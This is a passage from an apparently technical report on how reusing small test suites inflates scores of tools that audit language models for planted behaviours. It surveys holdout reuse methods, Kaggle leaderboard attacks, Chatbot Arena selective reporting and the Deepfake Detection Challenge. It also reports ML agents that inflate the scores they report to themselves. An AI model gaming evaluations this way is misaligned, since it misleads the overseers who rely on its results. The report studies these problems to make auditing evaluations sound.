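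### Thresholdout, a reusable held-out set

The same group proposed a cheaper remedy a year later. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe Thresholdout, a procedure that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. Applied to auditing tools, it would work as follows:

1. The builder can study the development set freely, but can reach the held-out set only through the procedure. Someone sets a threshold T, a noise level and a budget in advance.
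2. The builder submits a version of the tool. The procedure computes its score on both sets and takes the difference.
3. It compares the difference with T after adding random noise to both.
4. If the difference falls below the noisy threshold, the procedure returns the development score. The builder learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
5. If the difference exceeds the noisy threshold, the procedure returns the held-out score with fresh noise added. It also deducts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
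6. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

The builder therefore learns about the held-out set mainly when a version has overfitted the development set. The noise hides the exact held-out score and the small differences that the builder of the 20-switch tool exploited. The budget limits how often the procedure reveals any held-out score. With n held-out items, the procedure can answer a number of questions exponential in n, provided that the number of overfitted ones grows no faster than roughly n².

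Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 numerical attributes and a random label, with both values equally likely, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier that took a vote among the 500 most strongly correlated. It scored over 63% on both the training and the held-out data, though it would do no better than chance on fresh data.

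They then repeated the experiment with Thresholdout, using a threshold of 4 points. The analyst no longer overfitted the held-out set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried real information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout was not preventing false discoveries simply by blocking every discovery.

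Thresholdout's guarantee comes from differential privacy, a concept that researchers developed to protect people whose records are in a database. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in a single item, and any set of outcomes O,

P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ O) + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, separate from the δ in Hoeffding's bound. When ε and δ are small, replacing one item hardly changes the probability of any answer. In a suite of test models, swapping one planted behaviour for another would hardly affect what the builder learns. The builder would therefore learn too little about any individual behaviour to fit a tool to it. The protection also holds whatever the builder does with the answers afterwards.

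### Limits on any such method

Adding noise to every answer lets an analyst ask roughly n² adaptive questions of a sample of n items, compared with roughly n when the answers are exact averages. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that, in the worst case, no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered this limit to about n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, so no such method can do much better than adding noise. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If each item has enough attributes, the limits hold even for a method with unlimited computing power.

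The proofs construct an analyst who uses the answers to work out which items are in the sample. They borrow a technique for tracing pirated films, in which a company watermarks each customer's copy differently so that it can identify a culprit even if several customers blend their copies. Similarly, a method that answers accurately reveals which items it holds. Hardt and Ullman's analyst recovers one item at a time, using about n² questions for each. Steinke and Ullman treat the process as a television series, in which the company cuts off each pirate it catches before the next episode, and their analyst needs only n² questions in total. Once the analyst has recovered almost the whole sample, they can easily find a question on which the sample is misleading.

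Elder objects that these attacks need an analyst who already knows the data's distribution. That assumption makes no sense in a machine-learning competition, because someone who knew the distribution would have no reason to enter. Ordinary adaptive analysis might therefore be much safer than the limits suggest.

The objection is less reassuring for auditing tools. The hard part of the attack is identifying the items in the sample, and a tool's builder already has them, because they may have planted the behaviours or can read AuditBench's published list. However, the hardness results describe the worst case rather than the usual one, because the analyst in the proofs is trying to make the method fail, while a real builder is trying to make a tool that works.

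### Can any of this protect a dozen behaviours?

Thresholdout, a method for reusing held-out data, keeps its guarantee only if the held-out set is very large. Suppose a builder wants to score 100 versions of a tool, with all 100 scores within 10 points of the truth at 95% confidence, and sets an overfitting budget of one. The theorem in Dwork and colleagues' 2015 paper requires about 1.4 million held-out behaviours. By Hoeffding's bound, giving each version its own fresh set would take only about 41,500 in total.

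According to the paper, the settings in its proof are not meant for direct use, and its experiment worked with looser ones. The looser settings don't suit a small suite either. The experiment's 4-point threshold is eight times the standard error of an accuracy measured on 10,000 items. On 14 behaviours, eight standard errors is 75 points, so the procedure would nearly always return the development score and the held-out models would be almost useless.

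Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found the same weakness across this family of guarantees. Even after they tightened the bounds, the methods needed very large samples to beat plain splitting of the data. Their attacks on Thresholdout, using samples of 5,000, did far less damage than the theory allows, so Thresholdout may perform much better in practice than its guarantee.

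Their alternative, Guess and Check, lets the analyst propose an estimate and a margin, and checks both against held-out data. This gives much tighter results when the analyst's guesses are mostly right. But it still has to estimate an average from the held-out set, and with 14 behaviours the Hoeffding margin is 36 points before any reuse.

Nakkiran and Błasiok's Generic Holdout is a more modest and more promising method. It reports only whether a claim passed a test that the researcher specified beforehand, never a score, and the researcher stops after a small number of passes. If the researcher makes up to s attempts and stops after k passes, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most sᵏ·p, where p is the false-positive rate of each test.

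Suppose a builder claims that a new version beats the old one on 14 secret behaviours, with the standard deviation of 0.35 and correlation of 0.8 used earlier. For a single attempt at the 5% level, the new version must win by about 10 points. If the builder can make up to 20 attempts and stops at the first pass, each test must use a false-positive rate of 0.25%, which raises the required win to about 20 points. If the builder continues until a second version passes, each win must be close to 30 points.

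So a small secret suite can confirm a large improvement, even after a fair number of failed attempts. It can't detect small improvements or measure how large an improvement is. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping further held-out data to measure the size, which would require more behaviours (the number is calculated in a later section).

### What tool builders see besides the score

All these methods assume that the builder learns about the held-out items only through a narrow channel. The counting argument for adaptive reuse shows how narrow it has to be. If the builder receives b bits of information about the suite, there are at most 2ᵇ tools that the builder could end up with, and the margin becomes

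t = √( (b · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

For 14 behaviours at 95% confidence, 5 bits of information give a margin of about 51 points, and 35 bits give a margin of 100 points, at which the guarantee rules nothing out. An AuditBench score is a count of successes out of 896 and can carry almost 10 bits, so four scores are enough to reach that margin. A table of successes by behaviour can carry 84 bits, and the transcripts, at about 25,000 tokens per run, are larger by many orders of magnitude.

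This measures how much a builder could learn about the suite, not what the builder does with that knowledge. Reading transcripts is one of the best ways to improve a tool honestly. A builder who notices that the agent never calls text completion has learned something that probably applies to other behaviours, while one who notices that it never asks about Russia has mostly learned an answer to the test. Both discoveries can raise the score by the same amount, so someone who sees only the score can't tell which one raised it.

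*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives some idea of how much the extra access matters. In its experiment, Claude-based research agents developed machine-learning models on eight datasets, most with between 5,000 and 50,000 validation items. Agents that received only scores showed little sign of overfitting. A fresh agent could largely match their results from a 32-token summary of the strategy, without access to the validation data. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as those that saw full scores.

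The researchers then gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. The instructions changed along with the access, so access alone may not explain the whole gap. Builders of auditing tools usually have the same kind of access but no such instructions, so they probably fall somewhere between the two conditions.

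The summaries also served as a test for overfitting. When Bertran and colleagues had fresh agents rebuild the overfitted models from short summaries, the false gains disappeared. The test identified every overfitted checkpoint and cleared 91% of the others. It works because 32 tokens are too few to describe the peculiarities of 5,000 validation items, but they may be enough for a small suite. A summary such as "ask about animals, flattery, Russia, citations and AI regulation" is shorter than 32 tokens and covers 5 of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. A fresh agent could use it to rebuild an overfitted tool that still scores well on the same suite.

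Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, refined AuditBench's own tools on 12 models that covered only six behaviours. To avoid running the full agent for each design decision, they told a language model what the planted behaviour was and had it judge whether a tool's outputs gave strong evidence of that behaviour. They used these judgements to choose among 9 steering strengths, 11 filter settings for the sparse autoencoder and 15 for the logit lens.

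Picking one of 15 settings conveys less than 4 bits of information, and neighbouring settings make nearly the same errors, so these choices probably inflated the scores very little. The effect of free-form design work is harder to assess, because there is no natural limit on how much a filter or a prompt written in plain language can encode about six known behaviours. The builders report that the sparse autoencoder and activation oracle needed several stages of filtering, which they developed by repeatedly checking results against these evaluations.

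The effect on AuditBench's headline figures is probably limited, because most of the suite's models weren't used in this work. If the tuning inflated a tool's score by 10 points on only those 12 models, the average over all 56 would rise by about 2 points. If the same inflation carried over to every model with the same six behaviours, the average would rise by about 4. This dilution doesn't apply to other builders who now develop tools on all 56 models.

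## What Kaggle competitions show about leaking a hidden test set

The theoretical limits on reusing a test set describe the worst case, so they don't show how much harm ordinary reuse does. Some of the best evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that has hosted more than a thousand machine-learning competitions. Most of them keep a second test set hidden until the end, so researchers can measure how closely contestants fitted their entries to the first. A few researchers have also deliberately attacked Kaggle's scoring to find out how much information a contestant can extract from the reported scores alone.

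### Public and private leaderboards

Contestants in a typical Kaggle competition receive training data with the correct labels and test data without them, and they submit a predicted label for every test item. Kaggle randomly splits the test set into two parts and doesn't tell contestants which items are in which part. The score on one part appears immediately on a public leaderboard. The score on the other part stays secret until the competition ends, and then decides who wins. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied a competition on photo quality with 12,000 test items, of which 3,600 counted toward the public score and 8,400 toward the secret one.

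The public part corresponds to the suite a tool's builder has been using, and the private part to a fresh suite from the same pipeline. The difference between a submission's two scores therefore estimates the reuse gap. It doesn't measure the recipe gap, because a random split puts the same kinds of item in both parts.

The amount of information each public score reveals about the hidden labels depends on the metric. Accuracy on 4,000 labels can take only 4,001 values, so each score reveals at most about 12 bits. Log loss, another common metric, also depends on the confidence the contestant submits for each item. By choosing those confidences carefully, a contestant can work out several labels exactly from a single score.

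### Guessing at random and taking a vote

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs only accuracy scores and no knowledge of the task. For labels that are either 0 or 1, it has three steps:

1. Submit many sets of random guesses.
2. Keep those that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the label that most of the kept submissions chose.

In this invented example there are five hidden labels and five random submissions:

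| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|---:|
| Hidden labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Submission A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Submission B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Submission C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Submission D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Submission E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Vote of A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
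| Vote of A, B, C and the reverse of D and E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last row uses a refinement from the attack code that Hardt (2017) published in *Climbing a shaky ladder*. A mostly wrong submission is as useful as a mostly right one, because the attacker can reverse its answers.

The effect is weaker on a large test set, where random guesses rarely score far from 50%. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels only slightly more than half the time, but the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 public labels, 400 random submissions would raise the reported accuracy to about 57%, or about 60% with the reversals, while the accuracy on the private part would still be 50%.

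Rounding the scores does little to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt prove that it works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is much finer than that. Limiting the number of submissions helps more, since 400 submissions at five a day would take 80 days.

### Reading labels off the log loss

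Log loss is the average, over all items, of −ln p, where p is the probability that the contestant gave to the correct label. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, illustrates the weakness with two items and three possible labels. Suppose the contestant submits these probabilities:

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First item | e⁻² | e⁻¹ | the remainder |
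| Second item | e⁻⁸ | e⁻⁴ | the remainder |

The first item adds 2, 1 or about 0.70 to the total, depending on its true label, and the second adds 8, 4 or about 0.02. The nine possible combinations all give different totals. If Kaggle reports a log loss of 3, the total is 6, which can only be 2 + 4, so the first item has label 1 and the second has label 2.

For a real test set, Whitehill worked through the items in small batches. He submitted the known labels for items he had already solved, and a probability of one third for each label on items he hadn't reached, which adds a known amount to the score. He subtracted these contributions and searched for the batch labels that would produce the rest of the score. A batch of six items has 3⁶ = 729 possible labellings, and he could choose probabilities that gave each one a distinguishable score. He couldn't do this with seven, because the number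 of labellings grows exponentially while the range of possible scores stays fixed.

He tried the attack on a 2017 competition to classify cervical scans, which had 512 test images and allowed five submissions a day. Without training a classifier, he recovered every label in fewer than 100 submissions, reached a perfect log loss of 0.00000 and came fourth out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard, tied with several others.

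The second stage used a larger test set, and the 512 original images made up a quarter of it. Kaggle based the leaderboard on those 512 images until the end, so Whitehill appeared to have a perfect entry for about two weeks. When Kaggle scored the whole set, he fell to 225th. He had submitted one-third probabilities for every new image, so he ranked even that high partly because the organisers had reused the old images. Whitehill advises judging contestants only on items that have never contributed to a reported score.

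He also simulated the more usual arrangement, where the public score covers an unknown part of the test set. With 512 public items hidden among 2,048, the attack recovered 94% of the public labels when the scores had five decimal places, but 48% when they had two. Guessing would recover 33%. Rounding is therefore a better defence against this attack than against the majority vote.

A secret auditing suite could leak in a similar way. If a tool submitted the same ten guesses for every model, any score above zero would suggest that at least one of those ten behaviours was in the suite. Twenty such submissions, each with different guesses, would screen 200 candidate behaviours, and a few more would narrow down which of them were in the suite.

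### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it is clearly better than the contestant's previous best. Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses the error rate on the hidden labels, so lower is better:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say 1 percentage point.
2. The contestant submits an entry, and the algorithm computes its error rate.
3. If this beats the last reported rate by more than one step, the algorithm reports it, rounded to the nearest step.
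4. Otherwise it repeats the last reported rate.

Suppose a contestant's first entry has an error rate of 30.2%, which the Ladder reports as 30%. If the second entry has an error rate of 29.6%, the Ladder still reports 30%, so the contestant can't tell whether the entry was slightly better or much worse. A third entry at 28.7% is a clear improvement, so the Ladder reports 29%.

This deprives the majority-vote attack of information, because random submissions soon stop setting new records and the attacker learns almost nothing from the rest. More generally, a one-point step allows only about 100 improvements, however many entries the contestant submits. A short list of those improvements describes everything the contestant has learned. This limits how many different entries they could end up with, so a union bound becomes useful again.

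The guarantee covers only the best score so far. After k submissions scored on n items, the reported best differs from the true best by at most about

(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

up to a constant. Exact scores can be wrong by about √(k/n). Ignoring constants, with 10,000 items the Ladder's error grows from 0.11 after 100 submissions to 0.12 after 10,000, while the error of exact scores grows from 0.10 to 1.

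The Ladder does honest contestants very little harm. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions from the photo competition through a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, and the rankings barely changed. A few entries in the top ten swapped places, but the differences between their scores were not statistically significant.

Cheating is easier with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds. The same would apply to teams of tool builders who share what they learn from a common test suite.

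Hardt later found a way to keep the majority-vote attack going against the Ladder. An attacker who already knows some of the labels can get those items wrong on purpose at first, then correct a few with each submission. Each new set of random guesses then has a chance of counting as an improvement, so the Ladder keeps reporting new scores. Hardt's "shaky" Ladder adds random noise to both the comparison and the reported score. This reduces the error from about n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), or from 0.046 to 0.025 for 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms. He also proved that no method can beat the n^(−1/3) rate if the scores it reports for improvements are nearly exact.

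In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n was enough to neutralise most of the attack. That is 3 percentage points for 10,000 items, but 80 points for 14 behaviours. The original Ladder is also impractical for such a small suite. Its theorem guarantees that the reported best score stays within 10 points of the truth over 100 submissions, at 95% confidence, only with about 34,000 hidden behaviours. This is far fewer than Thresholdout would need, but not much better than using a fresh suite for every version.

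### What happened in 120 real competitions

These attacks show what a contestant could do. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied real contestants' behavior by comparing public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, which they examined in three ways.

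They first plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. If contestants had been fitting their entries to the public items, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off. In all but one of the 34 competitions, the two rose together. The gap between them did not appear to grow even in the largest competition, which had 35,247 submissions.

The researchers then looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. In two of the four largest competitions, the public and private scores matched closely. In the other two, they differed by about 1 percentage point, and the public scores were higher in only one of those.

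The last and most sensitive test measured how often a random split of the test items would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Large differences were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions, so there may well have been some overfitting. However, the test treats submissions as independent when many are near copies of each other, and with hundreds of thousands of test items, even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

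Five accuracy competitions had unusually large gaps, and all five had something wrong with their test sets. In one, the organisers hadn't split the data randomly. Three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from just seven people.

That last competition closely resembles AuditBench, which has had hundreds of runs on just 14 behaviours. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting, and no auditing suite has nearly that many. Their reassuring result therefore doesn't cover the test sets that auditing researchers have, which are more like those in the exceptions.

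### Why there was so little overfitting

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that contestants who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry is clearly better than their last one are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Roelofs and colleagues cite theoretical work on two other possible causes. Contestants' models tend to make the same mistakes, so thousands of submissions may amount to far fewer independent attempts. Tasks with many possible labels are also harder to overfit than tasks with two.

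Incentives probably helped too. The private score decides the prize, so contestants who fit their entries to the public items are mostly fooling themselves.

Some of this should carry over to auditing tools. Successive versions of a tool are usually similar, and a sensible builder ignores tiny improvements. But a builder who publishes results on AuditBench is not scored on a private leaderboard, and can read the transcripts of every failed run, whereas Kaggle contestants saw only a score.

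### Answers hidden in the data

A contestant can also do well on both leaderboards because of leakage, which *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines as the introduction of information about the answer that a model shouldn't have. That information can come from the test data themselves, even if no one studies the reported scores.

In the 2011 Social Network Challenge, hosted on Kaggle, contestants had to predict which users of a network were connected, using data with the names removed. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein won by matching much of the network to their own copy of Flickr, the photo-sharing site the data came from, and looking up the connections. In the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest about detecting breast cancer, Perlich and colleagues found that patients' identification numbers helped to predict who had the disease. This was probably because the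 organisers had combined groups of patients with different cancer rates and numbered each group separately.

A random split into public and private items can't expose this kind of problem, because the identification numbers are equally informative in both halves. The scores agree, so the entry looks sound until someone uses it on patients from another hospital. The equivalent in auditing is a construction artefact, a feature that a model has only because of how researchers planted its behaviour. A fresh suite from the same pipeline wouldn't expose a tool that relied on such an artefact, just as it wouldn't expose one that relied on the name PRISM-4.

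### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

One Kaggle competition did use test data from a different source. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook and its partners launched in 2019, contestants built programs to detect videos in which software had replaced one person's face with another's. The organisers hired actors and made 100,000 fake clips for training. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that the public test set contained 4,000 clips of new actors. The private set contained 10,000, half made by the organisers with yet more actors and half collected from the internet.

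Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports a best accuracy of 82.56% on the public set and 65.18% on the private set. The entry with the best private accuracy had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and the next four finishers had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. The two accuracies belong to different entries, so the 17-point difference doesn't show how much any single detector's accuracy fell. The five winners' log losses on each half of the private set are more informative. Lower is better, and giving every clip a 50% chance of being fake would score 0.69.

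| Winner | Organisers' new clips | Clips from the internet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 |

All five did well on new clips from the organisers' pipeline, even though these had unfamiliar actors and some new visual effects. On clips from the internet, they did little better than chance by this measure. So nearly all of the failure came from the change of source, which corresponds to the recipe and planting gaps, and very little can have come from reusing the public test set.

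Log loss makes the result look somewhat worse than it was, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Given one real and one fake clip from the internet, the best detectors would rate the fake as more suspicious about 73% of the time. Some of what they had learned applied to the new clips, but their predicted probabilities were badly calibrated for them.

Of the top five detectors, NTechLab's was the best on the organisers' clips and the worst on the internet clips, while the two weakest on the organisers' clips were the two best on the internet clips. An entry could reach the top five by being excellent on either half, and selecting entries this way tends to produce an inverse pattern even if doing well on one half doesn't hurt performance on the other. Across all the submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found that detectors that were better on the organisers' clips were usually better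 on the internet clips too. A benchmark can therefore separate good tools from bad ones and still be a poor guide to which of the leading tools is best.

The organisers also added the logos of YouTube channels known for deepfakes to some clips, all of them genuine. A detector that had learned to treat those logos as a sign of fakery would get these clips wrong. The same trap would work in auditing, where a suite could include harmless models that carry the same construction artefacts as the harmful ones.

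The challenge resembles the search for planted behaviours in that researchers manufactured the thing to be detected, then wanted to know whether detectors would work on examples they hadn't made. There are three important differences:

- The contestants trained their detectors directly on 100,000 fakes, which is a good way to learn a pipeline's quirks. Most auditing tools have no such training, though introspection adapters do.
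- Internet deepfakes are still deliberate fakes, and people often make them with the same type of software that the organisers mainly used. The step from a planted behaviour to one that arose in ordinary training could be larger.
- The organisers could find thousands of real deepfakes to test on. Auditing researchers have no comparable supply of naturally misaligned models.

The challenge is therefore good evidence that a tool can pass a fresh test from one pipeline and fail elsewhere, but we can't use it to predict how much auditing tools' performance will drop.

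*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a later contest whose organisers allowed one submission to the test server in the final phase, then rescored the leading entries on another private set. The rankings hardly changed, which is evidence that the detectors had not been fitted to the public clips. How much this shows about their performance on fakes from elsewhere depends on how different the private clips were from the public ones.

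### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. There is no fixed test set to memorise because new users keep bringing new prompts, but a company can still test many versions and publish only the best.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the expected score by about 50 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal model.

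They also ran an experiment on the site itself, submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena, the organisation behind the site, disputed much of this. It pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores were consistent with noise. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

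The 50-point and 11-point figures mostly measure different things. Singh and colleagues gave the simulated versions different underlying abilities, so part of the 50 points comes from picking a model that really is better. The organisers' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, simulated identical versions, which isolates luck, and argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The overlapping margins don't refute Singh and colleagues' point either, because a company that publishes only its highest score is exploiting ordinary noise. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first replies skipped this issue, and argued that hiding the other scores also deprives the public of useful information about how well companies are doing.

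For auditing, the most useful part of Arena's defence is the fresh votes, which steadily reduce the effect of luck on a published score. Nothing similar happens on a suite with 14 fixed behaviours. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing the score of every version tested, which tool builders could do with almost no effort.

Developers can still tune a model to the tastes of Arena's users, even when the votes are new. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts resembling Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 prompts, so the same gain might not appear on the live site.

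### AI agents that enter Kaggle competitions

AI agents now do much of the work of a Kaggle contestant, and they can try far more ideas. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests them on 75 past competitions. An agent never sees its score on the hidden test set, so it usually chooses between its attempts using a validation set held out from the training data. The benchmark then checks whether the chosen submission would have won a medal.

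The agents often choose their final submissions badly. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain is luck, since picking the highest test score favours submissions that happened to suit the test items. But *AIRA_2* also reports that agents use the same validation set to guide their search and to pick the winner, and that some find ways to inflate the scores they report to themselves. Bugs in the evaluation can also inflate scores, and an agent looking for high scores will tend to keep versions with such bugs.

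Nobody seems to have a reliable fix yet. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tried giving agents strict rules for validation, and separately had the surrounding software prepare a fixed validation split for them. The results were too noisy for a firm conclusion. The paper suggests that the problem may grow with the number of different validation methods an agent uses, rather than the number of submissions. This is plausible, because an agent that compares scores from several methods will tend to favour the most lenient one, but the researchers didn't test it.

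*MLS-Bench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Agents tried to invent better machine-learning methods, and the improvements they made through repeated revision carried over to a setting chosen in advance to differ from the others.

An agent that develops auditing tools would be in a worse position than most of these, because it would have a handful of behaviours to validate on instead of thousands of items, and it would probably read the transcripts. If it also designed its own evaluation, someone else should score the finished tool on models the agent has never seen.

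## What happened when machine-learning benchmarks were rebuilt

Researchers have reused some public benchmarks for decades, often with the correct answers freely available. Since 2018, several groups have checked whether the apparent progress on these benchmarks was real by building new test sets, as similar to the old ones as they could make them, and running existing models on both. Scores were usually lower on the new test sets, sometimes by more than 10 percentage points. But the models that did best on the old test set nearly always did best on the new one, which suggests that reuse caused little of the drop.

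This is some of the strongest evidence that people can reuse a test set heavily without fooling themselves. But many of the likely reasons they can do so don't apply to auditing suites, and language models have weakened the evidence even for ordinary benchmarks.

### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Its creators took them from Tiny Images, a much larger collection organised by search keyword. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, repeated the original procedure with photographs that CIFAR-10 had not used. They first traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword so that they could copy the mix of keywords, which mattered because the mix is odd. The most common keyword for airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber".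 One researcher then picked about 9,000 candidates, another removed the unclear ones, and the team sampled about 2,000 from the rest. They ran no models on the new images until the set was final, so the models' mistakes couldn't influence which images they chose.

All 30 models tested did worse on the new images. Standard networks fell from about 93% to 85%, and the best model fell from 97% to 93%. Retuning the models' settings recovered only about 0.6 points. Yet even small gains on the old images seemed to reflect real improvement. One training technique that had added only 0.12 points to a model's score on the old images added about 1.5 points on the new ones.

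In 2019, Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 images that researchers generally use for testing. ImageNet's builders had collected photographs from sites such as Flickr and paid online workers to select those that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues gathered other Flickr photographs from about the same period and showed each to at least ten workers. They then chose 10,000 photographs with roughly the same selection frequencies (the share of workers who selected each photograph) as the old ones. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, a drop equivalent to losing about five years of progress.

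### How to read new scores against old ones

If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came at the end of the longest series of adjustments, and new scores should have levelled off. Instead, when Recht and colleagues plotted each model's new accuracy against its old accuracy, the points lay close to a straight line. For ImageNet the line was

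new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope is the number of points a model gains on the new test set for each point gained on the old one. At 1.11, a 10-point lead becomes an 11-point lead. A slope of 0.5 would mean that half of each improvement disappeared on new images. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so newer models had a larger advantage on the new test set than on the old one.

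It would be easy to conclude from this that newer models cope better with unfamiliar images, but harder images could produce the same slope. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier with skill s has an accuracy of

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

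where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Making every image harder by the same amount reduces the number inside Φ equally for every classifier. A classifier near 100% then loses only a little accuracy, because Φ is almost flat there, while a weaker one loses much more. Subtracting 0.45 inside Φ reproduces the 2019 CIFAR-10 results almost exactly:

| Classifier | Old accuracy | Predicted new accuracy | Actual new accuracy |
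|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best in the study | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| VGG, a standard network | 93.0% | 84.8% | 84.9% |
| An early neural network | 88.5% | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.0% | 73.1% |

The same calculation for the eight ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues highlight gives reductions between 0.31 and 0.36. A nearly uniform increase in difficulty therefore accounts for both sets of results and leaves little to be explained by test-set reuse.

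Recht and colleagues also showed how much the choice of images matters. They made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. When they used only photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, accuracy fell by about 3 points instead of 12. When they used the most frequently selected photographs, it rose by 2 points. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source, so a seemingly minor filtering decision could move scores by 14 points.

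They therefore blamed the images more than the reuse, but couldn't rule reuse out. If reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking and the slope would have stayed the same. That seems unlikely, because the oldest models had the least opportunity to adapt.

### A bias in the rebuilding itself

The new ImageNet photographs were less well matched than they looked. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, illustrate the problem using two piles of coins. Coins in one pile always land heads, and coins in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that landed heads every time. The records of these fair coins match those of the trick coins, but if flipped again they would still land heads only about half the time.

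Ten workers' judgements of a photograph are noisy in the same way. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr pool contained many poor ones. A Flickr photograph that most workers selected was therefore more likely than an ImageNet one to be a mediocre photograph whose score was too high by chance. In the original measurements, the new set had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old one. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each photograph, the average was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one.

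After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only 3.6 (±1.5) of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained, and the slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). So the newer models' growing advantage may have been a side effect of the matching, but the results still showed no sign of diminishing returns. The remaining 3.6 points could reflect reuse, other differences between the photographs, or both, and they couldn't separate the two.

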